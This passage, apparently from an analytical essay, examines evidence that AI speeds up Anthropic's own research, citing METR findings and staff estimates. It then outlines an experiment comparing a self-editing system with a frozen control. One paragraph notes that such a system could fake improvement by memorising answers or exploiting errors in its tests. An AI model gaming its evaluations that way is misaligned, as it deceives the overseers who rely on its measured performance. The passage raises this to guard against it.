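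The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. It also relies on Claude's own judgement. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how its staff did them, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation.

In November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing AI. Anthropic had given METR's researchers access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October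 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and concludes that growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

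Some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If both figures were right, bottlenecks could explain the gap. For example, making half of a job 12 times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. Other reports suggest that the slower part might be the work people still do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

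A doubling of speed doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's staff still choose the research questions and supervise the agents, and the company's resources also grew while its models improved. The doubling also doesn't show that progress is about to level off. If people are the main bottleneck, automating the tasks they still do could raise f sharply.

### What a convincing demonstration needs

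*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, notes that evaluations increasingly measure parts of the feedback loop, but don't yet identify how better AI research ability affects the productivity of later development. Company records alone can't easily show this effect, because models, staff, computers and budgets all change together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. AI labour would make such a trial cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

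A smaller experiment could test the whole loop. One system would rewrite its own search procedure, while a second, initially identical system would keep the original procedure throughout. Both would get the same computers and budget, and no human help. Neither would receive a new language model from outside, although the self-editing system could train one within its budget. The experimenters would record how many hours each system needed for each successive doubling of performance, measured on a scale with no nearby ceiling, such as tasks completed per error.

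Suppose the frozen system's first three doublings take 100, 200 and 400 hours, which makes a equal to 1 in the small model. If the self-editing system needs 85, 128 and 192 hours, f is about 0.4, and the feedback is too weak to prevent a slowdown. If it needs 62, 50 and 40 hours, f is about 1.3, and growth is accelerating without outside help. Using the frozen system as a control therefore lets researchers estimate both exponents as well as show whether self-editing is useful.

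Performance must be measured on tasks that the system never used to choose among its own revisions, using scoring code it cannot edit. Otherwise the system could appear to improve by memorising answers or exploiting errors in the tests.

The experiment also needs several rounds of self-improvement, because one round can show only that the revised procedure beats the original, as the evolved hyperagent editors did. To detect rising returns, the experimenters would have to freeze a copy of the procedure at each of several rounds, then compare how much each copy improves the same new agent on the same budget. Each comparison needs repeated runs, since luck can strongly affect a single search.

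The closer the system is to the threshold, the longer the runs must be. If af is 1.3, three or four doublings might be enough. If it is 1.05, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and ordinary variation between runs could hide the trend for a long time.

Experimenters also need to wait long enough before deciding that a search has stopped improving. If improvements come at random, on average once every 100 hours, each gap between them has about a 5% chance of lasting 300 hours or more even though nothing has changed. If each wait tends to be twice as long as the last, the experimenters must keep doubling the time they allow. They could then change one fixed part of the system, such as the language model or the class of solutions it may consider. If progress resumes, the plateau was not a ceiling on what further search could achieve, although it may have been one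 for the original setup. If it doesn't, there may be a ceiling, or the search may have needed some other change.
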